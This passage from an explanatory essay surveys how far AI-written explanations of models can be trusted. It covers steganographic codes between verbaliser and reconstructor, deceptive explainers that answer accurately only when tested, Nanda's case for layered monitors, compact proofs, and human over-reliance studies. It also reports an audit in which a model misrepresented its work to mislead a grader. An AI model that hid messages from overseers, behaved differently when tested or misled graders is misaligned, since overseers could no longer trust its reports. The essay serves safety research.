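NLAs avoid this problem because their reward comes from reconstructing the activation, not from a judge's opinion. But this creates a different risk, steganography, in which the explanation carries a hidden code. The verbaliser and the reconstructor learn together, so they could develop a private convention. For instance, the verbaliser might mention the topic first when the input text is friendly and last when it is hostile. The reconstructor would learn to use the order, while a human reader would see only an ordinary paragraph about the topic.

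Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewriting explanations before giving them to the reconstructor. They shuffled the bullet points, paraphrased the text or translated it into French. These changes keep the meaning but should destroy a code that depends on order or wording, so if the reconstructor relied on such a code, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would fall sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training continued.

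Two other changes reduced the FVE substantially. In one, the researchers shortened each explanation to two or three sentences, and in the other they removed contradictory claims to make it more coherent. Both changes removed information as well as altering the wording, so the researchers do not consider the drop clear evidence of a code.

The tests are good evidence against a code based on order or wording, but they can't rule out one based on the claims themselves. If the verbaliser always invents the same king's name for a certain kind of activation, the name is still there after translation into French. The NLA that started from false descriptions might pass these tests, because its false claims would survive a paraphrase, so a separate test is needed to check whether the claims are true.

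Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a hidden code would probably emerge with enough training, although they have not seen one in their main runs. They credit the initial training on readable summaries with preventing it so far. A developer who trains an NLA for longer, or starts it differently, would need to repeat the tests.

### When an explainer misleads on purpose

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an NLA produced signs that the model had misrepresented its work to mislead a grader. Those signs call for the same caution as the NLA's other claims about intentions. The model was not acting as an explainer, but explainers also have graders they might mislead.

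Deliberate deception is harder to detect than ordinary error. If an honest but imperfect explainer is right about 95 of 100 randomly chosen features, it will probably be right about a similar share of the rest. A deceptive explainer could describe every feature accurately except the few it was hiding. It might also give more accurate explanations when it recognised a test. Its accuracy on a random sample would then reveal very little about the features that matter.

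Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs may offer some protection. The verbaliser is rewarded for conveying what is in the activation, so it may report something that the target would conceal if asked. But the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, and Denamganaï found that changing a single claim barely affects the reconstruction, so the reward may do little to discourage a single important omission. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model trained to react to a secret trigger may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

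The people who provide an explanation may have reasons to mislead. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* quotes the view that most situations in which people request explanations are adversarial, because the two sides have opposing interests. A bank, for example, could choose an explainer that makes the bank's decisions look fair.

### Nanda's argument for several safeguards

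Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, criticises an argument he used to believe. According to this argument, a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but it would find it much harder to fake its internal workings, so interpretability is the way to detect deception reliably. Nanda replies that methods for studying a model's internals have equally serious problems:

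- They miss features and leave part of every activation unexplained.
- Researchers have no correct answers against which to measure their progress.
- Besides some clean structure, models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases.
- To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers would need to understand nearly all of it, and nobody knows whether 99% would be enough.
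- A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

Nanda adds that studying larger models will probably require help from language models, which is another source of error. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He expects that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour will be that reliable for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

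He still thinks interpretability is worth having as one layer of defence among several. Cheap probes could screen everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to slower, more accurate checks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes himself as a convert to probes, which he finds boring but effective. A method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the others, as long as it fails in different cases. For example, if three checks each miss 20% of dangerous behaviour, and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

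0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If all three checks fail in the same cases, the share is still 20%. Goel and colleagues' results are a reason to worry about such shared failures when the checks all rely on similar language models.

Amodei is more hopeful. At present, developers discover a jailbreak only when someone tries it. He thinks that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

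One commenter on Nanda's post suggests a way to avoid having to prove that deception is absent. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception might be. Another replies that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address. A third doubts that the "understood" part would be safe, because it could still carry information that researchers had not noticed.

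Nanda's position fits the current evidence better. Tools that read a model's internals have helped in some audits and made no difference in others, as one would expect of a useful but unreliable safeguard. Nanda does not rule out a breakthrough, especially if many AI systems begin to do the research.

### What each remedy assumes

The main ways of checking an explanation rest on different assumptions, so they fail in different situations.

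| Remedy | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tests | The explanation predicts what a particular change will do | Other causes, and inputs that nobody tried |
| Predicting unseen cases | The new cases resemble those that matter | Correct predictions that did not need the explanation |
| Models with known answers | Planted faults resemble natural ones, and the explainer has not seen the answers | Faults of a kind that nobody planted |
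| Several unrelated explainers | Their mistakes are independent | Mistakes they all make |
| Formal proofs | Someone can state the property exactly | Anything outside that statement |

Causal tests require the least trust in the explainer, as long as the method of making the change is simple. Patching is simple enough, but editing an NLA's explanation is not, because the change then depends on another language model.

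Predictions made from an explanation need to be compared with what someone could have predicted without it, as Karvonen and colleagues' results with NLAs showed. Checking a score from a language model against later results can also help validate it. For example, Singh and colleagues found that models with higher readability scores on hidden tests also tended to be more useful to data-analysis agents.

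Testing an explainer against known answers is useful only if the explainer has to work them out. A published circuit may be a poor test for Claude, which could recite much of it from memory. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting behaviours in a model and keeping them secret.

Agreement between several explainers is easy to obtain but may be weak evidence, because they may share the same mistakes. Researchers could use CAPA to choose models whose mistakes differ, but models that err differently on exam questions could still make the same mistakes about a network. Combining different methods may be better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used an attribution graph to check an NLA's account of the ignored tool result.

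### Proofs about small networks

A formal proof can use an explanation without anyone having to trust the explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and were right 99.92% of the time on average.

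The researchers found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one less, so most of its attention goes to the largest number, which it copies to the output.

Running a model on every possible input would prove how accurate it is, but the number of inputs grows far too quickly for this to work on larger models. With four numbers, there are already 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues instead used their explanation to reduce the number of cases. For any part of the model that the explanation did not cover, they assumed the values that would reduce accuracy the most. The table shows three of their 102 proof strategies.

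| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Separate the model's three paths and check each one | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how the head selects and copies numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee less, because the explanation does not describe the model perfectly. A wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker but not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method can grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, whatever produced it. Even an explanation from a deceptive language model could not produce a false guarantee, as long as the proof was valid.

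This fully answers the regress argument for the property in the proof, but so far only for very small networks. In larger ones, each unexplained part adds a small error, and a proof must allow for the worst way these errors could combine. The guarantee can then become useless even if the actual errors are tiny. A proof also needs an exact definition of the property, which exists for "outputs the largest number" but not for "does not deceive its users".

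### Learning about a model through conversation

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should teach people about itself. Over a long conversation, it would keep track of what a person knows and where she is confused, and adjust its explanations to suit. The aim is for people to keep up with models that may come to know things no human does. In a hypothetical example, a chess AI teaches a player a concept unknown to human players by setting puzzles slightly beyond her ability.

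This approach assumes that the model cooperates. Kim and colleagues, including Nanda, accept that the approach could miss important behaviours, and recommend methods that examine a model's internals for high-stakes tasks such as detecting deception. They also suggest combining the two in what they call "open-model surgery", where researchers talk to a model while disabling or strengthening parts of it and ask it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with the results of each intervention.

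They have not tested this idea. Its main difficulty is that an honest model may also give inconsistent answers, because models often can't identify what researchers have changed in their activations. An inconsistency would be a reason to investigate further, but not proof of deception.

It would also be hard to measure how well such conversations work. A person's replies shape what the model says next, so two people may receive different explanations, and an experiment may not be repeatable with another group. Language models could act as the student in some tests, but then the problem of one AI judging another would return. Kim and colleagues therefore consider it essential to measure practical results, such as whether people can fix a faulty model faster after talking to it.

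## What do people do with explanations written by an AI?

People often read an AI's explanation when deciding, for example, whether to approve a loan or believe a news story. The explanation helps if it leads them to follow the AI's good advice more often and its bad advice less often. In several experiments, explanations instead made people more likely to follow both.

### Measuring over-reliance

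Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure it as a share:

over-reliance = wrong advice the person accepts / all wrong advice the person receives

Under-reliance, the opposite error, is rejecting correct advice. A study needs to measure both, because someone who rejected all advice would show no over-reliance.

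The numbers in this table are invented. A loan officer decides 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right in 80 of them.

| Invented example | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 85% | 90% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 40% | 60% |
| Difference | 45 points | 30 points |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

Without explanations, the officer accepts right advice in 68 cases and rejects wrong advice in 12. With explanations, the figures are 72 and 8. The officer has become worse at telling good advice from bad, but accuracy alone doesn't show this because the total number of correct decisions is still 80.

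With a more accurate AI, the same change can look like an improvement. If the AI were right in 95 cases, an officer with these acceptance rates would make about 84 correct decisions without explanations and 88 with them, but could make 95 by accepting everything.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in earlier research that seemed to favour explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

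### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME identified as most influential.

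On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations were 5% more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on ones that people found easy, and the researchers suspect that participants learned to ignore the AI.

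The explanations for the logic questions had nothing to do with how the AI worked. The researchers found no automatic method that could write reasonable ones, so they adapted explanations from an exam guide and made up arguments for the wrong options. These arguments were plausible, and they made people do worse when the AI was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also tried adding an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

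Participants' opinions did not reliably reflect these results. On beer reviews, 70% rated the AI's help useful when it came with expert-written explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

A chatbot can write a full argument instead of highlighting words. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had deliberately written the claims to be hard to check. For each claim, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, read ten relevant passages from Wikipedia, said whether the claim was true and explained why. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often participants were right when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

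| What participants saw with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who saw the AI's explanation of whether a claim was true or false accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. They judged 74% of the claims correctly, slightly fewer than if they had accepted every verdict. They took about one minute per claim, while people who read the passages took two and a half minutes and were about as accurate overall.

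Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. People without help saw neither an explanation nor a verdict, so the experiment can't show how much of the over-reliance came from the explanation and how much from being told "true" or "false".

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then let them revise their ratings after seeing feedback from an AI. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false". Others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to justify the wrong label about half the time.

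A false label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points more than a false label alone did. The researchers generated several explanations for each headline and selected the best, so the results reflect careful deception and may overstate the effect of ordinary mistakes.

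Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower their rating much further after reading an honest explanation.

The study included trivia as well as headlines, and at least one trivia item was mislabeled. The researchers treated "The black box in a plane is black" as true and counted an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The figures above are for headlines only, so this mistake does not affect them.

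Knowledge gave people little protection against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves well informed about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. People noticed bad logic more easily, and explanations were less effective at making them believe false headlines when the reasons didn't support the conclusion. Similarly, in Si and colleagues' experiment, the most common reason people correctly rejected ChatGPT's verdict was that its explanation contradicted itself.

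### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from an explanation if an answer is right. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each was correct. The questions were hard enough that most participants could not rely on their own knowledge.

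The researchers used the AUROC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

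A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The shortest was a single sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the longest typically ran to 115 words. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but did not help them recognise mistakes. Their average AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the single sentence.

People were also less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the model's reliability better. They did not answer more of the questions correctly themselves, probably because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer. Wording that matches the model's confidence could still help users decide when to look for another source.

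### Experiments with newer models

All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested several frontier models on 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers had told the model to argue either for or against it.

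The models changed beliefs substantially whether they argued for the conspiracy theory or against it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguing for it. These results are evidence about persuasion and don't show how often people over-rely on advice.

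How people use a model's explanations may also matter. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) analyses conversations in which people learned about a subject from a language model. Asking for help was associated with gains in confidence among people who showed insight during the conversation, and with losses among those who showed little. This doesn't establish that reflecting on an explanation causes the gain, because people who reflect more may differ in other ways.

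More capable models give wrong advice less often, which should improve decisions overall. But if they also contradict themselves less, people will lose one of the few clues that helped them catch ChatGPT's mistakes.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance. Across five studies, 731 people had to decide which of four exits was the way out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted its path through the maze, which went through a wall whenever the suggested exit was wrong.

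On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), the highlighted path reduced over-reliance, but on small and medium mazes it made no clear difference. Checking whether a drawn path goes through a wall is much less work than solving a maze of that size. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but did not help, because matching them to the maze took too much effort.

In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong exit, but the group had only 15 people.

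The researchers explain these results by weighing costs against benefits. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile if:

chance the advice is wrong × gain from correcting it > cost of checking

One of the studies paid participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always finds the mistake, checking is worth an average of 0.2 cents at the lower payment and 10 cents at the higher one. As this would predict, participants accepted wrong advice less often when the payment was higher. If the AI were wrong once in a hundred mazes, a check would be worth half a cent even at the higher payment, so people may reasonably check less as AI systems improve, which is a problem when a rare mistake has severe consequences.

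The effort of checking explains much of the difference between the maze studies and the others. Participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, so highlighting a few words could not save them much work. An argument about a logic question can take as much effort to check as the question itself. The book review results also fit, because people could easily see the AI's mistakes without an explanation.

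The effort of checking does not fully explain why people accept wrong explanations, however. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who received both the explanation and the Wikipedia passages spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they evidently read the passages. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages alone. The groups were small, so this difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that having the evidence beside the explanation solved the problem.

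The maze explanations had the further advantage of always describing the suggested route completely and accurately. Everyone could also see the walls, so a wrong answer could not come with a path that looked right. A chatbot, by contrast, can support a wrong answer with invented facts that look just like real ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to imperfect explanations or higher-stakes decisions.

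Explanations of a model's own workings are even harder for a user to check. A user could check Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, but had nothing like the wall in the maze to check its claim to have carried the 1 against. A loan applicant also can't check an explanation of why a bank's model refused her.

### What the law asks for

In the European Union, such an applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would enable them to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025, press release on case C-203/22).

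The ruling interprets the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice but need not hand over its algorithm. If it claims that some information is a trade secret, it must give it to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

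Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide by Agent Liability EU. The right applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The organisation that uses the system owes the explanation, so a loan applicant would ask the bank, not the company that developed the model.

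It is unclear when this right takes effect. A recent package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates apply to the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026. A bank could argue that the right depends on which systems count as high-risk, and that the rules for deciding this have been postponed. Until a court or the legislator settles the question, applicants can be more confident of the right from December 2027. The data protection right in the CJEU's ruling already applies.

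### Would a fluent but unfaithful account be enough?

Suppose the bank's model refused the applicant because of her address, and a language model writes her a clear, polite letter that attributes the refusal to her debts. The letter should fail the CJEU's standard, because it does not describe the principles that the bank applied in practice. It also gives her no effective way to challenge the decision. She might pay off a loan and apply again, only for the model to refuse her again because of her address.

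The letter should also fail under Article 86, which requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, because an invented reason is not an element of the decision the bank made. This standard leaves slightly more room for argument, since a letter can be clear without being true.

An incomplete letter is harder to judge. If her debts and her address both counted against her, a letter that mentions only the debts is still true, but whether it is good enough depends on how much the address mattered. The bank could attach SHAP scores for each input, but these can't reliably show what would have changed the result.

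The AI's role can also be hard to describe truthfully. A bank might tell the applicant that its model only advised a loan officer, who made the final decision. If the officer accepts nearly all of the model's refusals, including the mistaken ones, this account understates the model's influence. To describe that role accurately, the bank would need to measure how often its staff overrule the model when its advice is right and how often they do so when it is wrong.

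The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) and Article 86 set standards for an explanation but do not prescribe a technical test of whether it is faithful. The court did have to consider accuracy, and the judgment's headnote lists verification of the information among the subjects of the case. An authority with access to the bank's model could check the letter by rerunning the model with a different address. The applicant can't do this, and a convincing letter may persuade her that she has nothing to complain about. Authorities that wait for complaints could therefore miss the most persuasive false explanations, and would find more of them by testing a sample of letters themselves.
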